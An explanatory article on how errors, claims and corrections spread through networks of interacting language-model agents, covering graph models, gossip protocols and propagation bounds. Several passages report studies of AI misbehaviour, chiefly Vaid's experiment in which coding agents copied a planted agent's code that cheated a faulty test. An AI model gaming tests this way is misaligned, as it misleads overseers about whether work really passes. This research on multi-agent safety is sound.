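# How information spreads through networks of interacting AI agents

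## What is meant by a message's reach and its propagation time

Research in computer science and AI safety examines how many AI agents in a network end up acting on a given idea, error or instruction as they exchange messages, and how soon. The mathematics comes from two older lines of work. Computer scientists wanted to keep copies of a database in step, so they studied how news travels between machines that call one another at random. Researchers on marketing and public health studied how products and health advice pass between acquaintances. Both lines of work now apply to agents built on language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists network effects among the risks of such systems, including the spread of errors and the correlated failure of agents that run on similar models.

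Most of the theory is about two quantities. The reach of a message is the number or share of agents that ever act on it or pass it on. Its propagation time is the number of rounds until a stated share of the agents has it.

### Agents and the channels between them

An agent here is a language model set up to act and exchange messages, with its own instructions and memory. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, observes the outcome and plans again. One model can power many agents at once. Each running copy counts as a separate agent because it works from its own context, which is the text it is currently processing.

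A communication graph shows which agents can send messages to which others. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) represents agents as nodes, joins two agents with an edge if they exchange messages, and uses an arrow for a one-way link. An agent's degree is the number of other agents it is linked to. The shape of the graph depends on the channel.

Direct messages can produce a graph of any shape. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how Claude Code, a programming tool, can run a team in which each agent has a mailbox and teammates write to one another without going through the lead. If six agents can all write to each other, the graph has an edge between every pair, so it has 15 edges and each agent has degree 5. If five of them can write only to the sixth, the lead, the graph is a star in which the lead has degree 5 and each of the others has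 degree 1.

Agents can also communicate through a shared board or file. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a design in which agents have no direct contact and put everything on a public blackboard that each can read and write. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes looser arrangements, in which agents leave notes in a common memory and check it later. In a communication graph, a board appears as arrows from every writer to every reader. Six agents sharing one board therefore have the same graph as six agents who can all write to each other, but the board takes much less effort because a single entry is open to five readers and the writer need not address any of them.

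A chain of hand-overs has far fewer links. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes how control of a conversation can move from one agent to a specialist, such as from a triage agent to one that handles refunds. Six agents in a chain have five links, all pointing the same way. The two agents at the ends have degree 1, and the four between them have degree 2. By default, the next agent receives the entire conversation history, according to OpenAI's developer guide, so it also receives any earlier mistake unless a programmer filters it out.

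Judging by Reid and colleagues' industry consultations, firms rarely connected agents by design in mid-2026. The exceptions they noted were coding tools that start helper agents, and different employees' assistants that come across each other in the same document, calendar or codebase. In the second case, the document, calendar or codebase serves as a shared board, though nobody set it up as one.

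### Six agents, three rounds

Take six agents, A to F, at work on a contract summary, with these links:

```
A --- B
 \   /
   C --- D --- E
         |
         F
```

A and B have degree 2, C and D have degree 3, and E and F have degree 1. Agent A has misread the contract and believes it ends in March, but it ends in May.

The example requires a distinction between receiving a message and adopting it, which means acting on it or passing it on. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) makes this distinction in its model of a false claim. Each agent is in one of four states: it lacks the claim; it has received the claim but not repeated it; it asserts, uses or resends the claim as true; or it explicitly rejects the claim. The paper assigns these states based on the messages an agent writes, without guessing what the agent believes.

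A round is one step of the process, in which each agent may send once. Suppose that an agent which adopts the claim sends it to all its neighbours in the following round, and that nobody can pass on a message in the round it arrives. One possible run goes like this:

| Round | Who sends | New receipts | New adoptions | Received so far | Adopted so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody | A (the source) | A | 1 | 1 |
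| 1 | A to B and C | B, C | C | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | C to A, B and D | D | D | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | D to C, E and F | E, F | E | 6 | 4 |

In round 4, E writes to D, which already has the claim, and the process stops. The reach is four of the six agents, because B received the claim twice but never adopted it, and F received it once and dropped it. Counting receipt, the propagation time is one round to half the agents and three rounds to all of them. If we count adoption instead, half the agents have adopted the claim after two rounds, but all six never do. A propagation time therefore means little unless it comes with the share of agents and the event being counted.

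Niu and colleagues ran a real version with six instances of the model grok-4.3. They planted a false claim in one agent and compared three graphs: a ring (degree 2), a denser graph (degree 4) and the complete graph, which links every pair (degree 5). On average, 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 of that agent's neighbours adopted the claim. These numbers rose in proportion to degree because a third of the agents that received the claim adopted it on every graph. But reach among the five other agents averaged 20% on the ring and 33% on both denser graphs, so raising the degree from 4 to 5 did not increase it.

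### Upper and lower bounds, averages and guarantees

Networks of thousands of agents have too many possible runs to check one by one, so theorists prove bounds instead. An upper bound is a number that a quantity cannot exceed, and a lower bound is one it cannot fall below. In the six-agent graph, E is three links from A, and a message crosses at most one link per round, so a message from A needs at least three rounds to reach everyone. This lower bound on propagation time holds however the agents behave. If D always rejects the claim, reach has an upper bound of three, because E and F hear only from D.

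A correct upper bound on propagation time can be far above the actual time. In *On the push&pull protocol for rumour spreading*, Acan, Collevecchio and colleagues (2014) studied a process in which every agent contacts one random neighbour per round, and if either knows the news, both know it afterwards. They proved that the average time to inform everyone is below 4.6*n* rounds on any connected graph of *n* agents. For a thousand agents the bound is 4,600 rounds, but on a star the average is only 2. The bound is loose there because it must also cover a thousand agents in a line, where the average is about 1,333 rounds.

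Many results limit only the average reach over runs. In the six-agent example, suppose a fair coin flip decides whether each contact with an adopter makes the receiver adopt the claim. B then adopts with probability 5/8, which is the 1/2 chance of adopting directly from A plus the 1/8 chance (1/2 × 1/4) that A's contact fails but the claim arrives through C. By symmetry, C also adopts with probability 5/8. D adopts half as often as C (5/16), and E and F each adopt half as often as D (5/32). Adding these to 1 for A gives an average reach of 2.875 agents. But in a quarter of runs both of A's contacts fail and the claim never spreads beyond A, while in one run out of sixteen all six agents adopt it.

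In larger networks, the gap between the average and the bad case can be much wider. For example, suppose an error stays at its source in 99 runs out of 100 and reaches all 1,000 agents in the other. Its average reach is about 11, and someone who saw only that average would think the error harmless.

A bound that holds with high probability excludes such surprises, up to a small and stated chance of failure that usually shrinks as the network grows. Acan and colleagues define both kinds for propagation time. Their average spread time is the expected number of rounds until everyone knows the news. Their guaranteed spread time is the smallest number of rounds after which everyone knows it with probability at least 1 − 1/*n*, which for a thousand agents means 99.9%. They also proved how far apart the two can be:

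$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\,T_{\text{average}} \;\le\; T_{\text{guaranteed}} \;\le\; e\,\ln(n)\;T_{\text{average}}$$

With a thousand agents, the factor on the right is about 19. If the average time is 10 rounds, the guaranteed time could therefore be as long as about 190 rounds.

The bound that matters depends on the goal. The designer of an agent team who wants a correction to reach everyone soon needs an upper bound on propagation time, preferably one that holds with high probability, because the average time can be low even if some runs leave agents working from old information. A safety engineer who wants an error to reach few agents needs an upper bound on reach, again preferably with high probability. Lower bounds on propagation time also help the engineer, because they give the number of rounds available to notice an error and stop it.

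The two interests conflict because a link that carries corrections also carries errors. Habiba and Khan (2025), in *Revisiting Gossip Protocols*, recommend random message-passing among agents because an alert eventually reaches all of them, but warn that false data spreads the same way. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied both kinds of message in one network. Each of 256 coding agents saw six neighbours' work from the previous round, and one planted agent kept submitting code that cheated a faulty test. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the test, the share was 12% instead.

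### Four premises that most bounds share

The independent cascade is a standard model behind bounds on reach, and *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (Zhang, 2026) states it in full. Each edge of a graph has a probability, and a set of agents has adopted at time zero. An agent that adopts in one round gets a single chance, in the next round, to convert each neighbour that has not yet adopted, and succeeds with the probability on the connecting edge. Adopters remain adopters, and the process ends when a round adds nobody. The coin-toss version of the six-agent example is an independent cascade with 1/2 on every edge. Proofs in this tradition generally make four assumptions, each of which is questionable for real agents.

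A theorem about stars or rings assumes that the graph is known, so it helps only someone who can tell which of these the system is. But links between agents can appear while the system runs. For example, once a user has switched on the team feature, Claude Code may form a team that the user never asked for, according to Anthropic's documentation. Agents that meet by accident in a shared document also add links that aren't on any diagram.

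The proofs assume a constant transmission probability, which is the chance that one contact with an adopter makes the receiver adopt. In one of Vaid's tests, the model gpt-5.6-terra cheated in 17% of cases with no accepted cheat in view, 58% with one and 68% with three. If each of the three cheats had independently had the same chance of influencing the model as the single one, the last figure would have been about 89%. The one third in the grok-4.3 experiment was not a constant chance either. Niu and colleagues gave each agent private evidence with a reliability score. The two agents in six with the weakest scores adopted the claim whenever it reached them, while the other four never did. Reach stopped growing on the denser graphs because all the susceptible agents had already adopted the claim.

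Most proofs treat a message as a token that each agent either has or lacks, which assumes that it arrives unchanged, but language models rephrase what they pass on. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. Its accuracy on factual questions about the articles fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Current models probably lose less, but researchers still have to decide what counts as "the same message". In one of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the trick spread even though its text kept changing.

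Much of the theory assumes that contacts are independent, so whether a message passes along one edge of the graph doesn't affect the probability that it passes along another. Each edge is then like a separate coin, weighted to land heads with that edge's transmission probability. *Outward Influence and Cascade Size Estimation in Billion-scale Networks* (2017) explains that one can therefore toss all the coins before the process starts, keep the edges that landed heads, and find the reach by counting the agents connected to the source by a path of kept edges. The results depend on this independence. If two agents each accept a false claim 20% of the time, both accept it in 4% of cases when they decide independently, but in 20% when they always decide alike. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) uses the same numbers for two mistaken beliefs. Copies of one model have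 the same weights, the numbers set by training, so a false claim worded well enough to get past one copy will probably get past the next. Teams of copies are the default in Claude Code, which runs each new teammate on the lead's current model unless the user's instructions or settings name another.

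## Graphs used to model networks of agents

The distances between agents in a communication graph limit how soon information can reach them. When a system's links are unknown, theorists and experimenters use standard graphs, each built by a simple procedure.

Three statistics describe such a graph. The average path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents, averaged over all pairs. The clustering coefficient is the share of an agent's pairs of neighbours that are linked to each other, averaged over agents. In the six-agent example, C's neighbours are A, B and D, and only A and B are linked, so C's coefficient is 1/3. The degree distribution gives the share of agents with each degree. Except where noted, the figures below are for 10,000 agents with an average of ten links each.

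### Regular and random graphs

In a complete graph, every pair of agents is linked, so each of the *n* agents has degree *n* − 1, and the average path length and clustering coefficient are both 1. This is practical for a team of six, but 10,000 agents would need about 50 million links, and an agent that heard from everyone would have to read 9,999 messages each round.

A ring lattice places the agents in a circle and links each one to its nearest neighbours, here five on either side. The farthest agent sits 5,000 places away, and a message moves at most five places per hop, so it needs 1,000 hops. The average is half of that. *The structure and function of complex networks* gives it as *L*/4*k*, where *L* is the number of agents and *k* the number of neighbours on each side, which comes to 500 hops. Clustering is high because neighbours on a ring sit close together. Newman, in *Models of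 the Small World*, gives the coefficient for degree *z* as

$$C=\frac{3(z-2)}{4(z-1)}$$

With ten links per agent, this is 2/3. Much of what an agent sends therefore goes to agents that also hear from one another.

A random graph has the same 50,000 links, but each joins a pair of agents chosen at random. An agent has about 10 neighbours, 100 agents at two hops, 1,000 at three and 10,000 at four, so about four hops cover the network. In general, as Newman explains, the number of hops is roughly log *N* / log *z* for *N* agents, so it grows very slowly with the size of the network. There is almost no clustering, because two neighbours of an agent are no more likely to share a link than any other two agents. The clustering coefficient is therefore *z*/*N*, or 0.001. Degrees vary by chance, mostly between 4 and 16. In more than a third of such graphs, at least one agent has no links, so no message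 can reach it.

A random regular graph removes that variation because it is chosen at random from all the graphs in which every agent has the same degree. With degree 10, an agent can have at most 10 others at one hop, 90 at two, 810 at three and 7,290 at four, or 8,200 in total. Some agents must therefore be five hops away, and the average distance is a little over four. Clustering is about as low as in the random graph. Random regular graphs are useful mainly for proofs, because no result can depend on a few agents having unusually many or few links.

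### Small worlds

Networks of human acquaintances resemble a ring in that friends of one person often know each other, and a random graph in that chains between strangers are short. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people in Nebraska to pass letters through acquaintances to a stockbroker in Boston. The letters that arrived took about six steps on average. Newman doubts the exact figure but accepts that the chains are short, which later work confirmed.

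In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz published a method for building graphs with both properties. It starts from a ring lattice and, with probability *p* for each link, moves one end to an agent chosen at random. At *p* = 0 the ring is intact, and at *p* = 1 the result is close to a random graph. Newman reports that their simulations used 1,000 agents with ten links each, and that the average path was 50 hops on the intact ring, 7.4 with 1.6% of links rewired and 3.6 with a quarter rewired. The average path on a fully random graph was 3.2 hops.

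Newman and Watts later proposed a version that keeps the whole ring and adds random shortcuts to it. It is easier to analyse, partly because every agent stays connected to the rest. Newman, Moore and Watts, in *Mean-field solution of the small-world network model*, calculate its path lengths from how the number of agents reached from a starting agent grows with each hop. On an intact ring of 10,000 agents with five neighbours a side, each hop adds ten agents, five at each end of the stretch already covered. Adding shortcuts equal to 1% of the ring's links gives 500 shortcuts with 1,000 ends, so about one agent in ten has a shortcut. Each shortcut that the growing stretch meets starts a new stretch elsewhere on the ring, which also grows by ten agents per hop and meets shortcuts of its own. Growth speeds up until the stretches run into one another.

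In a ring of 10,000 agents, the average path is 500 hops without shortcuts. The step-by-step equations predict that adding shortcuts equal to 1% of the links reduces this to about 13 hops, 2% to about 10, and 5% to about 7. Rewiring the same share of links has nearly the same effect, because each moved link leaves only a small gap in the ring.

The first few shortcuts added to a ring shorten its average path the most. According to Newman, about 5½ shortcuts halve the average path and 56 cut it to a tenth in a large ring of any size. Adding 56 shortcuts to a ring with 50,000 links would therefore reduce an average path of 500 hops to about 50. An engineer who checked a random 1% of the links would more likely than not find none of the shortcuts.

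Rewiring 2% of the links changes little in the agents' local connections. A triangle survives if all three of its links stay in place, which happens 94% of the time. Clustering therefore falls only from 0.67 to about 0.63, and roughly three quarters of the agents keep exactly the same links.

Some theorems about "small worlds" concern a simpler graph. *First passage percolation on the Newman-Watts small world model* (2015) starts from a cycle of *n* agents, each with two neighbours, and adds each remaining possible link with probability ρ/*n*, which gives each agent about ρ shortcuts on average. A long cycle contains no triangles and random shortcuts create few, so results for this graph apply to networks with short paths but little of the overlap between neighbourhoods that the name "small world" suggests.

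### Hubs

In all the graphs so far, most agents have a similar degree. Preferential attachment produces hubs, which are agents with far more links than most. Agents join one at a time, and each newcomer makes a fixed number of links, here five, to agents already present. It chooses each agent with probability proportional to that agent's current degree, so well-connected agents gain links faster. In a large network, the share of agents with at least *k* links is 30/(*k*(*k* + 1)). In a network of 10,000 agents, about 30 have 100 links or more, and the largest hub typically has several hundred. In a random graph of the same size and average degree, the best-connected agent has about 24 links.

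| Graph (10,000 agents) | Average path length | Clustering | Degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | all 9,999 |
| Ring lattice | 500 | 0.67 | all 10 |
| Small world, 2% rewired | about 10 | about 0.63 | nearly all 9 to 11 |
| Random | about 4 | 0.001 | mostly 4 to 16 |
| Random regular | about 4 | about 0.001 | all 10 |
| Preferential attachment | between 3 and 4 | below 0.01 | from 5 to several hundred |

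The last four graphs have similarly short paths, but they differ in how many others one agent can reach in a single round. A hub that adopts an error and writes to all its contacts exposes hundreds of agents, while an agent in a random regular graph can expose at most ten.

### Short paths that agents cannot find

Milgram's letters showed that short chains exist and that people could find them while knowing only their own acquaintances. In 2000, Kleinberg's *The Small-World Phenomenon* treated these as separate properties. Its model places agents on an *n* × *n* square grid and gives each one links to its near neighbours and a fixed number of long links. The chance that a long link ends at a given agent *d* steps away is proportional to *d*<sup>−*r*</sup>. At *r* = 0, distance has no effect on where long links end, as in the Watts-Strogatz model. A larger *r* makes long links shorter on average.

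One message then has to travel from a source to a target. Whoever holds it knows the grid, the target's position and the long links of agents that have already held it, but not the long links of anyone else. Kleinberg proved the following about the expected number of steps *T*, where *c* stands for constants that do not depend on *n*:

$$T \ge c\,n^{(2-r)/3}\ \ (0\le r<2),\qquad T \le c\,(\log n)^2\ \ (r=2),\qquad T \ge c\,n^{(r-2)/(r-1)}\ \ (r>2)$$

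The lower bounds hold for every method that uses only this local knowledge. The upper bound at *r* = 2 requires only that each message holder pass the message to the contact nearest the target.

At *r* = 0, the agents within *n*<sup>2/3</sup> steps of the target make up roughly *n*<sup>−2/3</sup> of the grid, so a message has to visit about *n*<sup>2/3</sup> agents before it finds a long link to one of them. Without such a link, it must travel the last *n*<sup>2/3</sup> steps along the grid. Much shorter paths exist, but an agent's position does not indicate whether its long link leads the right way. At *r* = 2, long links are spread evenly over all scales of distance, so from any position the message needs about log *n* steps to find a link that halves the remaining distance. It has to do this about log *n* times. When *r* is above 2, long links are too short to help much.

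Even at *r* = 2, the simple rule does not find the shortest route. Giakkoupis and Schabanel note in *Optimal Path Search in Small Worlds* that any two agents in that graph are at most about log *n* hops apart, but the search visits about (log *n*)² agents.

These results describe growth, so they are of little use for predicting search among 10,000 agents. A grid of that many agents has a side of *n* = 100, so *n*<sup>2/3</sup> is about 22 and (log₂ *n*)² is about 44. With equal constants, the curves would cross only near a million agents. In simulations, *Kleinberg's Grid Unchained* (2018) also found that search on finite grids, even very large ones, is more robust than the theory of infinite growth predicts.

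For AI agents, the distinction matters when a message is meant for a particular agent. An agent that needs a contract held by only one other agent has to search for that agent, unless a directory lists it. If every agent that accepts an error repeats it to all its contacts, the error spreads without a search, because some copy will take the shortest path. A small-world network could therefore spread errors quickly but be slow to deliver a question to the agent that can answer it.

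### Agents at work on these graphs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks*, had eight copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, debate answers to science and mathematics questions. They compared a complete graph, a ring, a ring with a few rewired links (a small-world network), and random links that changed every round. The changing random links gave the highest accuracy at the lowest cost on several tasks, while the small-world network had intermediate accuracy and cost. On the GSM8K set of mathematics problems, however, agreement among agents rose more smoothly in the small-world network than with changing links, where it fluctuated and sometimes got worse.

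Eight agents are too few to show a small-world effect. On a ring where each agent has two neighbours, the farthest agent is four hops away, and there are no triangles to preserve. Unlike the small world, the winning design had only random links, and those links changed between rounds. Testing a random graph with fixed links would have shown which difference mattered.

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger test, with agents on small-world graphs, preferential-attachment graphs and graphs that link nearby points on a plane. The agents could write only to their neighbours, and each gave an answer after a set number of rounds. In one task, all the agents had to settle on the same value, 0 or 1. In others, they had to elect one leader, pair up, choose groups so that no two neighbours were in the same group, or pick coordinators so that every link touched at least one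 coordinator.

With 4, 8 or 16 agents, ten models current at the time solved between 67% and 100% of the agreement tasks, but only 7% to 73% of the coordinator tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, solving 80% of all tasks. Grötschla and colleagues tested only one cheaper model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 20 to 100 agents, and its success rate fell to near zero at 100.

That fall may be less dramatic than it looks, because a run counted as solved only if the whole network got it right. If each of 100 agents independently chose correctly 97% of the time, fewer than 5% of runs would succeed. In the smaller networks, Gemini 2.5 Pro fully solved only 62% of the grouping tasks, but an average of 96% of links joined agents in different groups. The headline scores are averaged over the three kinds of graph, so we can't tell from them whether hubs or triangles helped. With four agents, the three kinds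 hardly differ.

The transcripts give more direct evidence of how errors spread. Agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including false statements about the graph itself. In one run with the model o4-mini, four agents formed a complete graph, and three of them had worked this out and agreed on a plan. In the last round, the fourth said that the graph was a star with itself at the centre. Two of the three believed it and dropped the plan. The third noticed the contradiction and kept to the plan, but the group failed. In another run, two neighbours told each other early on that they were pairing with other agents. Both of those pairings failed, but neither neighbour wrote to the other again, so each ended up alone because it relied on an outdated message.

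*Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) compared a ring with a small-world network at up to 300 agents. The agents were simple learning programs, not language models. Each repeatedly chose among 16 actions with noisy rewards, and at some point the best action changed. The table shows how many steps the network took to recover under two rules. Under both, agents learned alone and sent messages only when they detected a change. Under the first rule, an agent waited long enough for messages to cross the network before changing its choice. Under the second, it changed its choice once it had enough evidence of its own, then revised it later if a neighbour had better evidence.

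| Agents | Ring, waiting | Small world, waiting | Ring, acting at once | Small world, acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 360 | 350 | 350 |
| 150 | 750 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| 300 | 950 | 800 | 410 | 400 |

With 300 waiting agents, the small-world network also cut messages from 54,000 to about 13,000, because agents that heard the news early didn't need to announce it. But its agents had four links on average, compared with two on the ring. Doubling the links on a ring halves the longest distance between agents even without long links, so the comparison doesn't show that the long links alone caused the improvement.

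Alshammari and Bennis attribute the ring's slowdown to its long distances, but the small-world column suggests that distance is only part of the explanation. Recovery time there also more than doubled between 10 and 300 agents, although the longest distance between two agents in such a graph grows only logarithmically. Another possible cause, included in their formula for recovery time, is the wait for the slowest agent to gather its evidence, which tends to lengthen as agents are added to any graph. The rule for when to act affected recovery time more than the graph did. Agents that acted at once recovered in about 400 steps on both graphs.

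### Links that the recipes leave out

These methods all fix the graph before the agents exchange any messages. The links that language-model agents add as they work often depend on what they have just read. An agent that suspects a mistake may start a helper agent or message an agent it has never contacted, and the new link then carries the suspicion or the mistake itself. Wang and colleagues cite analyses in which language-model agents spontaneously formed patterns like small worlds. That would be some reason to use small-world graphs, but it doesn't show whether new links form exactly where an error is. Wang and colleagues also propose deliberately adding shortcuts between the least and most certain agents, though they did not test this.

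When links are temporary, their order matters. Suppose A and B exchange messages only in round 1, and B and C only in round 2. A claim can travel from A to C but not from C to A, yet a graph drawn from the full message log would show a two-hop path in both directions. A snapshot of a single round can miss most of an agent's contacts. An agent that writes to two new contacts every round has written to 20 agents after ten rounds, but its degree in each snapshot is only 2.

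Many working systems are also organised in ways that none of the graph-generating methods would produce. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) addresses this by converting the AgentsNet graphs into chains, hierarchies and centralised structures while keeping the agents, models and prompts the same.

A shared board changes the distances between agents the most. If the board counts as a node, the agents that use it form a star around it. If the 10,000 agents on the ring all read and write one shared file, any agent can reach any other in two steps through it, and the average path drops from 500 hops to just under 2. Unlike a hub in the preferential-attachment model, the board is not an agent and cannot reject a false claim. It keeps each entry until someone deletes it, so an agent that opens the file a week later can still receive the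 claim. How far the claim spreads depends on who opens the file and when, and the graph does not include that information.

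## Proved limits on how fast a message spreads

Two limits on propagation time follow from simple counting. As in the six-agent example, a message needs at least as many rounds as there are links between the source and the farthest agent. And if each agent that has the message tells only one other agent per round, the number of agents that have it at most doubles each round, so reaching *n* agents takes at least log₂ *n* rounds.

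On the ring lattice of 10,000 agents, distance is the stricter limit, requiring 1,000 rounds when doubling requires only 14. In a complete graph of a million agents, distance requires only one round, but doubling requires 20. The doubling limit applies only if agents write to one recipient at a time, so it doesn't apply when they post to a shared board. If each agent can send ten messages per round, the number informed can grow elevenfold each round, and six rounds could be enough to reach all million agents.

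### Random calls in a complete graph

How close a process comes to these limits depends on how agents choose their contacts. Under the push protocol, every informed agent passes the message to one random neighbour per round. Receiving the message is the same as adopting it here, because an agent that receives it passes it on in every later round.

On a complete graph, the time can be worked out from the share *x* of agents that are still uninformed. Each of the (1 − *x*)*n* informed agents calls a given uninformed agent with probability about 1/*n*. The chance that all of them miss it is about *e*<sup>−(1−*x*)</sup>, so after one round the uninformed share is

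$$x_{\text{next}} = x\,e^{-(1-x)}$$

At first, almost everyone is uninformed, so nearly every call reaches a new agent and the number of informed agents doubles each round. This phase takes about log₂ *n* rounds. Towards the end, nearly everyone is calling, but they call at random, so many calls go to the same agents. Each uninformed agent has a 1/*e* (37%) chance of being missed in a round, so the number of uninformed agents falls by a factor of *e* per round. At that rate, going from *n* uninformed agents to none takes about ln *n* rounds. The total is log₂ *n* + ln *n*, which for a million agents is 20 + 14 = 34 rounds.

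Frieze and Grimmett, in *The shortest-path problem for graphs with random arc-lengths* (1985), proved that the ratio of the actual time to this sum tends to 1 as the network grows. In 1987 Boris Pittel showed that the difference also stays small. The average is now known almost exactly. *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph* (Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser, 2020) puts it about 1.18 rounds above the sum, or 34.9 rounds for a million agents. The paper's variance implies a standard deviation of only 1.3 rounds. About 14 extra rounds are enough to reduce the chance that any agent is still uninformed to one in a million, because each extra round cuts that chance by a factor of *e*.

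In the pull protocol, each uninformed agent asks one random neighbour per round and learns the message if that neighbour has it. An agent stays uninformed only if it asks another uninformed agent, so the uninformed share goes from *x* to *x*² each round. The table starts from the round in which 500,000 of the million agents are informed.

| Rounds later | Still uninformed under push | Still uninformed under pull |
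|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 303,000 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 151,000 | 62,500 |
| 3 | 65,000 | 3,900 |
| 4 | 25,000 | 15 |
| 5 | 9,600 | 0 |
| 10 | 65 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

*Asymptotics for Pull on the Complete Graph* (2021) reports that pull takes an average of log₂ *n* + log₂ ln *n* rounds, plus a constant, to reach all *n* agents. For a million agents, that is about 24 rounds plus the constant. Pull is slow at the start because a lone informed agent has to wait for another agent to ask it, which doesn't happen in 37% of rounds.

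Push-pull, the process that Acan and colleagues studied, combines the two, so a call can pass the message in either direction. In each early round, an informed agent makes one call and receives one on average, so the number informed roughly triples. Push-pull also uses fewer messages. Under push, nearly a million agents keep calling for the last 14 rounds, mostly reaching agents that already have the message. Karp and colleagues proved in 2000 that push-pull reduces the number of transmissions from order *n* log *n* to order *n* log log *n*. For language models this could matter more than the rounds saved, since each message takes up space in the recipient's context.

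These calculations assume that every contact succeeds. If each push persuades its recipient only half the time, independently of the others, the number of adopters at first grows by a factor of 1.5 each round instead of 2. In the last phase, an agent remains unpersuaded each round with probability *e*<sup>−1/2</sup> instead of *e*<sup>−1</sup>. Reaching a million agents takes about 34 + 28 = 62 rounds. Halving the transmission probability slows the spread by a factor of less than two, and the message still reaches everyone because adopters never stop pushing it.

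Push also takes order log *n* rounds on hypercubes, random regular graphs and random graphs with just enough links to be connected, according to *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023). A message can therefore spread about as fast as in a complete graph without each agent needing thousands of contacts.

### Bottlenecks and conductance

When agents call each other at random, a message can spread slowly even if all the paths are short. In a star of 1,000 agents, no two are more than two hops apart. Under push, however, the centre tells one random agent per round and often picks one it has already told, so informing all of them takes about 7,500 rounds. Under pull, a message that starts at an outer agent can't spread until the centre happens to call that agent, out of 999 it could call. Push-pull needs only two rounds, because the outer agent calls the centre in the first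 and all the others call the centre in the second. Similarly, a message from the lead of an agent team spreads much faster if all the workers check the lead's notes every round than if the lead writes to one random worker at a time.

Push-pull is also slow on two stars whose centres are linked. With 500 agents in each star, any two agents are at most three hops apart, but the message crosses between the stars only when one centre calls the other. Each centre calls the other with probability 1/500 per round, so the wait averages about 250 rounds. Giakkoupis, Saribekyan and Sauerwald give this as an example in *Spread of Information and Diseases via Random Walks in Sparse Graphs* of a graph where the time grows in proportion to the number of agents.

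Conductance is a standard measure of such bottlenecks. For a set *S* of agents, let vol(*S*) be the sum of their degrees and cut(*S*) the number of links that leave the set. The conductance of the graph is the smallest ratio of the two, over all sets with at most half of the total volume:

$$\varphi=\min_{0<\mathrm{vol}(S)\le \mathrm{vol}(V)/2}\ \frac{\mathrm{cut}(S)}{\mathrm{vol}(S)}$$

In the six-agent contract example, the minimum comes from the set of D, E and F. Their degrees add up to 5 and one link leaves the set, so φ is 1/5. A single star has the highest possible value, 1, and a large complete graph has about 1/2. For the two joined stars, φ is 1/999. For the ring lattice of 10,000 agents, it is 0.0006, because 30 links leave a half-ring whose degrees add up to 50,000.

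Giakkoupis (2011) proved in *Tight bounds for rumor spreading in graphs of a given conductance* that push-pull informs everyone within order (log *n*)/φ rounds with high probability, on any connected graph and from any source. The main idea is to track the volume of the informed agents instead of their number. Take an uninformed agent with *d* neighbours, *g* of them informed. Under pull it learns the message with probability *g*/*d* and then adds *d* to the informed volume, so on average it adds *g*, the number of its links to informed agents. The average total gain across all uninformed agents is the number of links leaving the informed set, which by the definition of φ is at least φ times the informed volume. The informed volume therefore grows by a factor of at least 1 + φ per round on average, until it reaches half the total. After that, a similar argument shows that the uninformed volume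 shrinks.

Pull alone can be slow to start, as in the star, so the proof uses push first. Push carries the message from any source to an agent with the highest degree, and pull carries it from there to everyone else. The analysis of pull also covers the push stage, because if a sequence of calls takes a message from one agent to another by push, the same calls in reverse order take a message back by pull.

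No better bound is possible from *n* and φ alone, because some graphs have distances of order (log *n*)/φ. On other graphs the bound is far too high. For the two stars, (ln *n*)/φ is about 6,900, but the message takes about 250 rounds. The constants are also large. For a complete graph of a million agents, Giakkoupis's explicit bound for pull is thousands of rounds, but the actual time is about two dozen. The theorem is useful for showing that a family of graphs has no serious bottleneck as it grows, but simulation is a better way to find the number of rounds for a particular system.

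Low conductance slows agents that call at random, but agents that plan their calls can avoid the delay. Chierichetti, Giakkoupis and colleagues (2019), in *Rumor Spreading and Conductance*, point out that agents can elect a leader, build a tree of shortest paths from it and each call their parent in the tree. In the two-star example, the two leads would write to each other. A small φ is therefore weak evidence that an error will spread slowly among agents that choose their contacts deliberately.

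### How agents with few links speed up hubs

On preferential-attachment graphs, the time taken by push alone or pull alone grows as a power of *n*, while push-pull takes order log *n* rounds. In 2011, Doerr, Fouz and Friedrich proved that push-pull takes only order (log *n*)/(log log *n*) rounds if no agent calls the same neighbour twice in a row. This is faster than on a complete graph.

*Why Rumors Spread So Quickly in Social Networks* attributes the speed to agents with few links. Suppose hubs A and B are linked and each has 100 neighbours. If A has the message, the chance that either calls the other is about 2% per round, so the direct link takes about 50 rounds. Now suppose agent C has only four neighbours, including both hubs. C gets the message by calling A within about four rounds and passes it on by calling B within about four more, so it travels from A to B in about eight. Preferential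 attachment produces many agents like C, because newcomers make few links and tend to choose hubs. In a complete graph every agent has *n* − 1 neighbours, so none can act as a quick relay.

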